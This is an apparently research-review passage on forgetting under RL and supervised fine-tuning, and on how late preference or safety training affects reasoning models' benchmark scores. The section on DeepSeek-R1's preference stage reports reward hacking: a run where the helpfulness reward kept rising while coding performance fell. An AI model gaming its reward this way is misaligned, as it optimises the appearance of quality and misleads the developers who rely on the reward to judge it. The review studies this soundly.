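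Suppose a model solves the divisibility problem correctly by formula on 30% of attempts and by listing the numbers on 10%, and gives the wrong answer, 52, on the other 60%. Reinforcement learning could reach perfect accuracy by eliminating the wrong answers and keeping the two methods in the same proportion, so that the model uses the formula 75% of the time and lists the numbers 25% of the time. The KL divergence from the original model would be log 2.5, or 0.92. Imitating a teacher who always lists the numbers would also reach perfect accuracy, but the divergence would be log 10, or 2.3.

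Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that this is why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths problems, chemistry questions and software tool use, and trained a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model to pick up a can. For each task, they compared many supervised runs with many reinforcement learning runs that had a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. They tested the language models for forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction-following and programming.

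Reinforcement learning barely changed scores on the old tasks, while supervised training raised scores on the new task but lowered them on the old ones. The difference was largest in maths, where even small gains from supervised training came with sharp losses on the old tasks. Maths was a demanding case because the supervised solutions came from DeepSeek-R1, whose long traces look very different from a small chat model's answers. Supervised training on the chemistry questions gave the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

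Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting regardless of the training method. The best they found was KL divergence from the original model, measured on prompts from the new task. They average over the original model's answers, whereas the usual training penalty averages over the new model's. In a toy experiment, they trained a small network to tell odd digits from even ones and measured how well it still recognised clothing. A quadratic curve in KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the toy experiment and 71% in the language models.

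In the toy experiment, measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34 to 58% of the variation. One measure, which explained 58%, weighted each change by its estimated importance to the old task, making it a crude version of the curvature term. This simplified form of the curvature account therefore leaves much of the variation unexplained. The slope account did somewhat better, as training steps that caused a larger KL change also tended to point more directly towards a higher loss on the clothing images.

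In the toy experiment, the researchers also worked out which correct labels would keep the network closest to its starting point. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Supervised training on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning matched that network's results. Forgetting therefore seems to depend more on the distribution a model ends up with than on the algorithm used to train it.

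Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with four Llama and Qwen chat models of 1 to 8 billion parameters in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained each model on instruction-following, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, then tested it on the other two tasks, as well as competition maths and two safety datasets. The answers used for supervised training came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. These are the results for the two larger models, in percentage points.

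| Model and new task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: average loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: average loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
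| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except when Llama models learned instruction-following. Models trained with a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm learned less than those trained with GRPO but mostly forgot just as little. Supervised training on the model's own correct answers still caused severe forgetting if the researchers sampled all the answers at the start. When they sampled new ones at the start of each pass through the data, forgetting was mild or absent. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that forgetting depended on whether the data was on-policy, not on whether training included wrong answers as well as right ones.

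The two studies disagree about how KL divergence relates to forgetting. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between them, so a linear fit would explain about 27% of the variation in forgetting. A small Qwen model lost 14 points on other tasks at a divergence of 3 in one run, but 0.9 points at a divergence of 35 in another. The model was learning a different new task in each run, so the relationship may be stronger within a task than across tasks. The estimates are also rough, since each used 100 examples.

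Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, report that reinforcement learning preserved more old skills than supervised training despite a larger KL divergence. This does not cleanly refute the idea that larger divergence goes with more forgetting, because they measured divergence on prompts from the old tasks and started reinforcement learning from the supervised model.

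Theory gives the general pattern qualified support. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) models an old skill and a new one as two bell curves. Supervised training on new data alone eventually removes the old curve, while an objective resembling reinforcement learning hardly disturbs it. But the second objective's target is a mixture that already includes the old behaviour. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) points out that such a comparison therefore depends on the targets as well as on the training method.

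Reinforcement learning can cause forgetting too. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, it did so once the new behaviour was far from anything the model already did. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model that handles images and text on reasoning rewards alone, and its score on a perception task fell by 7%. Supervised training may do little harm when the examples resemble the model's own writing. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a Qwen model after both had learned from a larger Qwen model. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the supervised Qwen model even beat the models trained by reinforcement learning. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar benefit from adapting safety examples to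 the model being trained.

Neither of the two main studies tested how a late preference stage affects reasoning, since both used verifiable rewards for the new task. On-policy preference training should also benefit from using the model's own answers, and Nemotron-Cascade's developers argue that reinforcement learning resists forgetting. But a preference reward keeps changing the model even when every answer is correct, so the model can drift further from where it started. Shenfeld and colleagues' proof that reinforcement learning finds the solution closest to the starting model assumes a pass-or-fail reward and conditions that neural networks don't generally meet.

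Preference training on stored answers may be riskier. In the chemistry experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues also tested SimPO, a relative of DPO, using pairs of right and wrong answers from other models. This caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. A late DPO stage that uses other models' answers might cause similar forgetting.

### Lost ability and suppressed ability

Lower accuracy after a late stage can mean that the model can no longer solve some problems, or only that it solves them less often. A user can recover a suppressed ability by sampling more answers or changing the prompt, but restoring a lost one requires new training.

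One way to tell them apart is to compare pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct, with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model always solves 80 of 100 problems and never solves the other 20. After a late stage, its pass@1 falls from 80% to 60%. If it now never solves 20 of the original 80 but always solves the other 60, its pass@16 also falls to 60%. If it can still solve all 80, but each on only three attempts in four, its pass@16 stays almost exactly 80%.

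The test requires problems whose answers are hard to guess, because random guessing on a multiple-choice test with four options gives a pass@16 of 99%. Even on suitable problems, an ability that appears once in 10,000 attempts will look lost at any practical k. Pass@1 and pass@k must also be measured at the checkpoint before the late stage, because training on verifiable rewards can itself raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k, as Phan and colleagues note from earlier work. The smaller variety of openings in the AIME comparison described earlier fits this pattern. A late stage could then lower pass@1 and raise pass@k by making the model's attempts more varied again.

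Shorter traces can also make an ability look lost. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. Switching it off cut the 32-billion-parameter model's maths accuracy from 43% to 12% without changing its weights. One of the four models, Qwen3-30B-A3B, scored about the same either way. If a preference stage shortens traces, researchers should compare checkpoints at similar trace lengths. They could also give the later checkpoint the first few lines of a trace from the earlier one. If it then solves the problem, it can still do most of the reasoning but has become less likely to start it.

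Some of the forgetting in the supervised experiments looks too sudden to be purely a loss of ability. After supervised training on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, Chen and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 41.6% to zero on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's chat answers with GPT-4's. When trained on the same puzzles with reinforcement learning instead, it scored 42.0%. The supervised model may have been answering ordinary questions as if they were arithmetic puzzles.

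Shenfeld and colleagues considered a similar possibility, that some lower scores reflect only a mismatch in format. They compared how the original and fine-tuned models represent random Wikipedia paragraphs. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern of similarities between paragraphs as in the original model, the reinforcement learning model scored 0.94 and the supervised one 0.56. Supervised training had therefore changed more than the format of the answers, though a model may be able to represent text differently and still reason about it.

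Brief retraining offers another test. Chen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a little retraining, or a carefully chosen prompt, brought back abilities that had seemed lost. Fast recovery shows that the damage is easy to undo, but the ability may still have been missing before the retraining. In the two-weight example, one step of gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.2 removes 96% of the damage from a move along x, the steep direction, and only 4% of the damage from a move along y. The move along x does more harm but is also quicker to repair. A fair test would also give the same brief retraining to a model that had never been through the reasoning stage, to see how much of the recovery is new learning.

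### Components that reasoning and safety share

If safety and reasoning depend on some of the same parts of a network, a late safety stage is more likely to disturb reasoning. Most of the evidence is about the reverse effect, where reasoning training damages safety. Yan and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and the share of harmful answers rose by about 5 percentage points on average. Training on the same kind of text with a simple copying task instead of reasoning caused almost no change, so the maths wording doesn't explain the rise.

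In Qwen3-4B, they then identified attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that focused on the empty reasoning section when the model refused with its reasoning mode off. Removing these heads weakened the internal signal of refusal more than removing random heads did. Because this was an intervention, it is good evidence that the heads support refusal, but it doesn't show whether they also support reasoning.

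The evidence on shared neurons is mostly correlational. Yan and colleagues used interventions to find neurons that matter for safety, then observed that these changed more during maths training than a control group did. They also measured "entanglement", or how far safety fell while maths performance rose within the same groups of neurons, and report that it correlates strongly with forgetting. A larger update could increase both entanglement and forgetting, so the correlation doesn't show that sharing neurons causes the damage.

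*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) describes more direct evidence from earlier work, in which switching off safety-critical neurons made models less safe and also worse at reasoning. This suggests that some neurons serve both functions, although switching neurons off is much cruder than a training update. The same paper compares two directions in the activations of a 3-billion- and a 7-billion-parameter model, one that separates refusals from compliance and one that separates correct from incorrect reasoning. The two directions were slightly opposed in most layers, with an average cosine of about 0.13 in magnitude, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means exactly aligned or opposed. The conflict between safety and reasoning therefore seems consistent but small.

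We can learn something about a late safety stage from evidence on reasoning training. The product g·s in the slope term is the same whichever stage comes first, so if a small reasoning update makes safety worse at a given checkpoint, a small safety update there should make reasoning worse. But the curvature terms are not symmetric in this way, and the weights and both gradients have changed by the time a late stage begins.

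Rojas Nunez and colleagues compared the attention heads that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct used for chemistry questions before and after reinforcement learning or supervised training. They found these heads by swapping in activations from altered questions and learning which swaps changed the answer. The reinforcement learning model kept about 68% of the original heads, and the supervised model kept 52%. Random selection would have kept about 51% and 46%, the shares of all heads that the two models used. The supervised model's overlap is therefore only slightly above chance, while the reinforcement learning model's is well above it.

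Reinforcement learning began from the supervised model, so it may have brought some of the original heads back into use. If so, supervised training had suppressed part of the old mechanism without destroying it. But chemistry was the new task, so the overlap doesn't directly measure how well the older skills survived.

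## Reasoning scores before and after the last stage in published training reports

An alignment tax is a loss of capability caused by training a model to be helpful, honest or harmless. The training reports for DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-32B and Rufus-Air include scores from just before and just after the last training stage, which give a rough measure of this tax. On AIME 2024, R1 gained 1.7 points in its last stage, Qwen3-32B lost 0.5 and Rufus-Air lost 1.25. Changes this small could easily be due to chance, and only Rufus-Air's last stage used a preference reward without also including verifiable tasks.

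### A mixed stage that raised scores

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two rounds of reinforcement learning. Between the rounds, the team fine-tuned the original pretrained model on about 800,000 examples. About 600,000 were correct solutions to reasoning problems, written by the model from the first round, and the rest covered tasks such as writing and translation. The second round turned the resulting checkpoint, Dev3, into R1.

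The second round lasted 1,700 steps. For the first 1,300, the model trained on problems in areas such as maths and code, with rule-based rewards. The team added general prompts and preference rewards only in the last 400 steps, and kept the rule-based rewards.

Two reward models supplied the preference rewards. The helpfulness model scored only the final answer, to limit interference with the reasoning. It was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers judged by another language model, DeepSeek-V3. The team matched the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers so that the reward model wouldn't learn to favour longer ones. The safety model scored the reasoning trace as well as the answer, so its rewards directly influenced the trace.

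| Test | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, % correct | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500, % correct | 95.4 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond, % correct | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench, % solved | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces, rating | 1746 | 2029 |
| IFEval, % correct | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| ArenaHard, score | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| Chinese SimpleQA, % correct | 66.9 | 63.7 |

Codeforces is a competitive programming site, and ArenaHard uses a language model to judge answers to difficult open-ended prompts. Every maths and coding score rose, but most rose only slightly. The jump in the Codeforces rating may exaggerate the improvement, because the rating comes from only ten contests and the score on LiveCodeBench, which tests similar skills, rose by just 1.3 points. Chinese SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, was the only test in the team's full list where the score fell by more than half a point.

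These gains show that a stage can include preference rewards and still end with better reasoning scores than it started with, at least if most of its training uses verifiable rewards. They don't show that preference rewards are harmless to reasoning, because the team added those rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps and published no scores from step 1,300. The table would look the same if the AIME score had risen by 4 points in the first 1,300 steps and then fallen by 2.3.

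R1 scored lower on some reasoning tests than R1-Zero, which the team trained from the same pretrained model with rule-based rewards alone. R1-Zero scored 88.1% on CNMO 2024, a Chinese maths competition, against 78.8% for R1, and 75.8% against 71.5% on GPQA. The gap predates the preference rewards in the last stage, since Dev3 was already at 77.3% and 71.2%. It first appeared when the team fine-tuned the pretrained model on a few thousand readable, conversational traces, and later training closed only part of it. R1-Zero was much worse at coding, however, with a Codeforces rating of 1444.

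One experiment by Guo and colleagues isolates the effect of a reward based on readers' preferences. R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese in its traces, so for R1 the team added a reward for the share of words in the right language. A program can compute this reward, but its purpose is to make traces pleasant to read. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. With the reward, maths scores were about the same and coding scores were slightly lower. Even a simple reward for readability can slightly lower scores, though this was a single pair of runs on a small model.

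### When the preference reward ran for longer

The team limited the preference rewards to 400 steps because it had found that longer training could lead to reward hacking. A supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* describes a run in which the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model's Codeforces performance fell. This resembles the overoptimisation curves that Gao and colleagues measured, though their falling curve was the score from a second reward model, not a coding score. The team attributes the decline to systematic errors in the reward model and notes that such errors can hurt performance on tasks that need complex reasoning.

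This is direct but limited evidence that training on a preference reward can hurt reasoning. The supplement covers one run and one benchmark, and it doesn't specify which prompts the run used or whether they included any verifiable tasks. If they didn't, the run is weak evidence about a mixed stage like R1's. The result is more worrying if they did, because verifiable tasks would then not reliably protect reasoning.

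The released model had much less exposure. The first round used 32 prompts per step, and at that rate 400 steps cover 12,800 prompts, although the team had collected about 78,000 general ones. The KL penalty probably added little protection. In the first round, its coefficient β was 0.001, and the team replaced the reference model with the latest checkpoint every 400 steps. The second round kept most of the first round's settings. If it also kept replacing the reference model, the penalty limited drift from the most recent reference checkpoint but didn't tie the model to Dev3.

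### Small losses in Qwen3-32B

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives scores for Qwen3-32B after each of its last three training stages. The first was reinforcement learning on problems with verifiable answers. The second, "thinking mode fusion", used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to answer with or without a reasoning trace. The last, general reinforcement learning, covered more than 20 kinds of task, including tool use and following instructions. The scores below are with the reasoning trace switched on.

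| Test | Score after reasoning stage | Change in mode fusion | Change in general stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | −1.9 | −0.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 68.4 | −1.2 | −1.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 68.8 | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| MMLU-Redux | 91.4 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| IFEval | 73.0 | +5.4 | +6.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 86.8 | +2.6 | +4.4 |
| CounterFactQA | 50.4 | +10.9 | +6.8 |

CounterFactQA is the team's own set of questions with false premises, which the model should point out instead of inventing an answer. The gains on it and on instruction-following are several times larger than the losses in maths and coding.

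Nearly four fifths of the AIME loss came from mode fusion, which had no preference reward. The Qwen team had tried to prevent a loss at this stage by using the model's own correct solutions as the examples with reasoning traces, but it also mixed in answers without traces. Chen and colleagues found that a model's own solutions can still cause forgetting when developers sample them all at the start. On LiveCodeBench, the general stage caused slightly more than half of the loss.

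Even the losses in the general stage don't isolate the effect of a preference reward, because the stage used three kinds of reward. Programs checked some answers, a language model compared others with a reference answer, and a reward model trained on human preferences scored the rest. Yang and colleagues conjecture that training on a broader range of tasks weakened the model's specialised ability to solve hard problems, which they accepted in return for versatility. If they are right, a broad stage with only verifiable rewards might have caused the same losses.

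With the reasoning trace switched off, the general stage raised AIME from 28.5% to 31.0% and GPQA from 50.4% to 54.6%, while LiveCodeBench barely changed. If the stage had damaged the model's basic knowledge of maths or science, these scores should have fallen too. The model may have become slightly worse at using a long trace, for example by stopping too early. Or it may have begun to write more of its working into answers without a trace, which could hide some damage. Trace lengths at each stage would help to separate these explanations, but the team reports only the scores.

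The largest Qwen3 model shows no sign of a loss on AIME. It scored 85.1% at the end of the reasoning stage and 85.7% when training was complete. The first figure comes from monitoring during training, so the test conditions may have differed.

### How much of a small change is noise

Qwen3-32B lost half a point on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems worth 3.3 points each. The Qwen team averaged the model's results over 64 attempts at each problem, so the loss is about 10 fewer correct answers in 1,920 attempts.

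There are two main reasons to be cautious about such a change. The first is sampling noise. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same checkpoint gets a slightly different score each time. If the model solves problem i with probability pᵢ, and makes k independent attempts at each of n problems, the standard error of its score in percentage points is

SE = (100 / n) · √( Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / k )

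where the sum runs over the problems. A problem that the model always solves, or never solves, adds nothing to this error. Suppose a model always solves 20 of the 30 problems, never solves 2, and solves each of the other 8 half the time. Its true score is 80%, and its standard error is 0.6 points with 64 attempts per problem or 1.7 points with 8. When researchers compare two checkpoints, both scores are noisy, so the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, at 0.8 or 2.4 points.

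By this rough standard, the half-point loss during Qwen3-32B's general stage is well within sampling noise. The 1.9-point loss during mode fusion is more than twice the standard error and is probably a real change on these 30 problems.

The second reason is that 30 problems are a small sample of competition maths, which can be fixed only by adding problems, not by making more attempts at the same ones. Suppose a late stage lowers the chance of success by 30 percentage points on three of the problems and raises it by 20 points on two others. With unlimited attempts, the score would fall by 1.7 points, with no sampling noise. But next year's competition might have fewer problems of the first kind and more of the second. If the 30 problems are a random sample of similar ones, the standard error of this change is about 2 points. The model has certainly become worse at these 30 problems, but it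 may not have become worse at competition maths.

Training is also partly random, so repeating a stage from the same checkpoint would produce a somewhat different model. Developers would have to run the last stage several times to measure this variation, which is expensive. The published comparisons for R1, Qwen3-32B and Rufus-Air each describe one finished model.

Qwen3-32B's scores on AIME, LiveCodeBench, GPQA and MMLU-Redux all fell during the general stage. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, and the four were independent, all four would fall by chance one time in 16. Together, the drops are weak evidence of a small real loss.

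### A stage with only a preference reward

The cleanest comparison comes from *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Amazon trained a model with 106 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, the model went through seven stages of reinforcement learning. Three covered reasoning, coding and instruction-following, three taught tool use, and the last used a preference reward. Like DeepSeek's developers, the team left the preference stage until last to limit reward hacking, but they warn that this order does not protect earlier gains.

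The last stage used 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, a public dataset about helpful and harmless behaviour, and no verifiable tasks. A publicly available reward model scored the answers. The team also penalised overlong answers, so the comparison measures the combined effect of the preference reward and the length penalty. The released model is the checkpoint from iteration 29.

| Test | Before | After |
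|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | 83.1 | 89.1 |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 38.6 | 53.0 |
| IFBench (instruction-following) | 80.0 | 80.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 85.0 | 83.75 |
| AIME 2025 | 90.0 | 90.0 |

The AIME 2024 scores are consistent with eight attempts per problem. If so, the loss is three correct answers out of 240, or three eighths of a problem. Chang and colleagues tested one of their earlier checkpoints repeatedly on AIME 2025 under the same conditions, and its scores differed by as much as 4.6 points. In a separate test on AIME 2025, the finished model scored 88.3% instead of 90.0%.

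The scores therefore show no detectable loss in maths, but they are noisy enough that a real loss of 2 or 3 points would be hard to rule out. Earlier stages had larger effects on the same kind of test. The reasoning stage, which used verifiable rewards, lowered AIME 2025 by 2.8 points and AIME 2026 by 2.6 while raising GPQA by 5.3. Those falls may also be noise, but they show that a drop of a point or two on AIME is not specific to preference training.

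The search stage came immediately before the preference stage, so its tests, which require the model to find and combine information from the web, allow another before-and-after comparison. Between the two checkpoints, the BrowseComp score went from 37.2% to 37.1%, and the score on a verified version of Humanity's Last Exam stayed at 51.1%. The score on Seal-0, a set of questions on which web searches return conflicting or unhelpful results, fell from 54.0% to 51.4%. Chang and colleagues don't attribute this fall to any single stage, but only the preference stage came between the two measurements. The fall could still be noise, particularly as the other two scores hardly changed. The team gives no LiveCodeBench or GPQA scores from immediately before the preference stage, so its effect on coding and science is less clear.

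The team's choice of prompts also partly explains the small losses. Training on the full HH-RLHF set made other abilities noticeably worse, especially coding and instruction-following. The team then removed the prompts whose example answers were missing or otherwise defective, about a third of the set. Prompts from another dataset, HelpSteer3, covered a wider range of tasks, but the reward model scored the answers unreliably. During training on these prompts, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction-following declined. Chang and colleagues give no figures for these failed runs.

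The team chose the released model's recipe after seeing other recipes do damage. A developer who used the first prompt set available might well have lost more reasoning performance. The failed runs also suggest that preference training does more harm when the reward model can't score the answers accurately.

Another experiment by the team supports this idea. In the search stage, a language model graded the answers somewhat inconsistently. The team compared two runs that differed only in whether GRPO divided the advantages by their standard deviation, the step that inflates small differences in score. On held-out questions, the run without the division scored higher at every matching point in training, with a range of 55.8% to 64.8%, compared with 49.7% to 58.7% for the other run. This was a different stage with a different kind of reward, but the same problem could arise with a noisy preference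 reward.

### Scores from before the last stage

Developers don't always test the finished model. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model from Zyphra that uses about 0.7 billion of its 8 billion parameters for each token. It first went through 1,480 steps of reinforcement learning, almost entirely on verifiable tasks in maths, puzzles and code. A last stage of 384 steps, which the team calls behavioural reinforcement learning, then trained it on chat, style and instruction-following.

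A reward model provided the reward in this last stage. For the instruction-following prompts, the team added a gate, which presumably withheld the reward from answers that broke the instructions, even if the reward model scored them highly. Such a gate wouldn't protect mathematical reasoning, because an answer can follow every instruction about format and still be wrong.

Some settings could have made side effects more likely. The team divided by the standard deviation in this stage but not in the earlier ones, and used no KL penalty at any stage. On the other hand, the last stage had the lowest learning rates, and the algorithm ignored tokens whose probability had already changed too much. It is hard to predict from these settings whether reasoning would suffer.

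ZAYA1-8B's headline scores on AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, both maths competitions, and on LiveCodeBench come from the checkpoint before the behavioural stage, so they don't show how that stage affected reasoning. Washbourne and colleagues disclose this and describe the last stage as a light polish aimed at chat and instruction-following, not at maths or coding. But it made up about a fifth of all the reinforcement learning steps. Comparisons with R1 on these tests therefore set a model that hasn't yet had its preference training against one that has.

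## Experiments that tune reasoning models for safety

The idea of an alignment tax predates reasoning models, and Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic studied it in 2021. In 2022, OpenAI reported that preference training had made its InstructGPT models less accurate on some public tests of reading and translation, and that mixing pretraining updates into the training made the drop smaller. The same year, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that preference training made small models worse at standard language tests but could improve larger ones. According to a summary by Wang, Yu and colleagues, Lin and colleagues later found losses in several skills and limited them most by averaging models' weights.

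Safety training may harm a reasoning model more than one that answers directly, because much of a reasoning model's accuracy depends on writing long traces, and refusals are usually short. Several groups have trained reasoning models to refuse harmful requests and then retested them on maths, science and coding. The results range from a 39-point drop in average score to a small gain.

### A large loss from short refusals

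*Safety Tax* named the loss of reasoning accuracy that occurs when developers train a reasoning model for safety. Its main experiment started from s1.1-32B, which had learned to reason by imitating about 1,000 traces. The researchers fine-tuned this model for five epochs, or passes through the data, on 1,000 harmful questions with safe answers. They tried two kinds of answer. In DirectRefusal, a dataset they built, every trace was the sentence "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. The other kind came from *SafeChain* (2025), a dataset in which long traces discuss the request before the answer.

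| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| After SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than the chat model had been before any reasoning training. Reasoning training had raised the average score by 23 points, and DirectRefusal lowered it by 31. The model may have begun to write one-sentence traces for maths problems too, without going back to working through the problem in its answer, as the chat model had done. Trace lengths on the maths tests would help to show whether this happened.

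SafeChain reduced accuracy less, but it also improved safety less. Average accuracy fell by 7 points, with 3 fewer correct answers on AIME, 14 on GPQA and 21 on MATH-500. Chance could explain the first two drops, but the drop on MATH-500 is about twice its standard error.

The researchers repeated the experiment on two other models built on the same chat model, measuring only GPQA for reasoning. DirectRefusal lowered the GPQA score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which had learned from R1's traces, from 55.6% to 40.4%, and that of LIMO-32B, which was trained on a small set of traces, from 49.5% to 34.9%. Harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 6.3% for the DeepSeek model and from 29.5% to 1.2% for LIMO-32B. After SafeChain training, the DeepSeek model answered only two fewer GPQA questions correctly, but its harmful answers fell only to 42.1%. LIMO-32B lost 8 points on GPQA after SafeChain training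 and its harmful answers rose slightly, to 30.5%, so losing reasoning accuracy doesn't guarantee a gain in safety.

*Safety Tax* presents its two stages as a simplified version of DeepSeek-R1's training, but R1 went through reinforcement learning in both its reasoning stage and its last stage. All three models in *Safety Tax* had learned to reason by imitation, and the safety stage was imitation too. The researchers acknowledge that their findings may not carry over to reinforcement learning. The experiment is good evidence that supervised training on refusals can badly damage a model that learned to reason from examples, but it does not test a late preference stage.

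### The conflict with SafeChain

*SafeChain* reported that fine-tuning on its data preserved maths and coding ability on every benchmark. Its researchers used a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to generate five answers to each of 50,000 prompts. They kept a prompt only if a safety classifier approved all five answers, then chose one of those answers at random, which left 40,000 examples. They fine-tuned two smaller R1-distilled models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on these examples.

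The scores are more mixed than claimed. LiveCodeBench scores barely changed for either model. On MATH-500, the 7-billion-parameter model gained 0.2 points and the 8-billion-parameter model lost 3.4. On AIME 2024, the smaller model fell from 40.0% to 33.3%, a difference of two problems, while the larger model rose from 16.7% to 43.3%.

That rise is probably due more to how the model was tested than to the training. *SafeChain* used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the likeliest next token, and allowed one attempt per problem. Such models can get stuck repeating themselves under greedy decoding, which is why the researchers added a repetition penalty to the coding tests. Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, measured the same 8-billion-parameter model at 39.2% on AIME before any safety training, using random sampling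 and four attempts per problem. The baseline of 16.7% therefore looks too low. So does the baseline on HumanEval, a basic coding test, where the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 39.0% to 63.4% after SafeChain training. Sun and colleagues measured that model at 89.6% without the training.

*Beyond SFT* independently tested the same data. After one epoch, the 7-billion-parameter model scored lower on all four reasoning tests, by 1.8 points on average, and was no safer. Qwen3-8B lost 3.0 points and became less safe on both safety tests. A small loss in reasoning therefore seems more likely than none, even for models related to the one that generated the data.

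In a further *SafeChain* experiment, the answers in the training data mattered much more than the harmful questions they responded to. *SafeChain* trained the same models on the same prompts, but with answers from GPT-3.5, an older chat model that writes no reasoning trace. The share of safe answers to the StrongReject requests rose above 95%, compared with 53% and 62% after training on SafeChain's own answers. But the 7-billion-parameter model's LiveCodeBench score fell from 39.3% to 14.5%, and the 8-billion-parameter model's from 40.4% to 17.4%.

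### Whether unfamiliar text causes the loss

GPT-3.5's answers had no reasoning traces, and GPT-3.5 is very different from the models trained on them. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests whether training models on such unfamiliar answers damages their reasoning.

In theory, training a model on its own correct answers should change it less than training it to imitate a teacher, as in the divisibility example. The gap can be much larger for refusals. If developers train a model to always give one fixed refusal that it would have written once in a million attempts, the KL divergence from the original model on that request is log 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats. *ThinkSafe* applies this principle by training a model on its own filtered refusals, and reports large safety gains with competitive reasoning performance on Qwen3 and R1-distilled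 models. The approach requires a model that can still refuse.

The refinement study instead starts from other models' answers and has the model that will receive the safety training rewrite each trace and refusal in its own words. If a rewrite is longer than 5,000 tokens or comments on the task, a filter restores the original text. The researchers then fine-tuned s1.1-7B on original or rewritten versions of three datasets. Before this fine-tuning, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests.

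| Safety data | Reasoning after original text | Reasoning after rewritten text |
|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 |

R1-ACT trains models to check each request in three fixed steps, while STAR-1 contains varied reasoning about written safety policies. Rewriting the data removed much of the damage to reasoning and left safety scores similar, with the average share of safe answers at 96% or higher in every case. Training on the rewritten data still lowered reasoning scores by 9 to 16 points.

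Repetition in the traces may matter at least as much as unfamiliar authorship. Rewriting helped most with DirectRefusal, whose 1,000 traces were all the same sentence, and helped R1-ACT, which also has a fixed structure. It helped STAR-1 by only 3.4 points, although another model had written that text too. If unfamiliar authorship were the main problem, STAR-1 should have recovered more. Putting a repeated sentence into a model's own words makes it more familiar, but it also makes it longer and more varied.

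The researchers also report that models whose outputs shifted more after safety training lost more reasoning ability. They measured this shift by comparing answers to MATH-500 problems before and after the training. A model that has stopped working through maths problems will write very different answers and get more of them wrong, so some correlation is almost inevitable and doesn't show that unfamiliar training text caused the errors.

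Their experiments with different mixtures are better evidence, because the researchers controlled the data. As the number of original DirectRefusal examples grew from 100 to 600, MATH-500 accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. With the total fixed at 600, replacing originals with rewrites raised accuracy from 29.0% to 66.4%. Both experiments included what appears to be the same condition, 600 original examples, but accuracy was 16.4% in one and 29.0% in the other. Individual runs may therefore vary considerably, though the direction of the effect is still clear.

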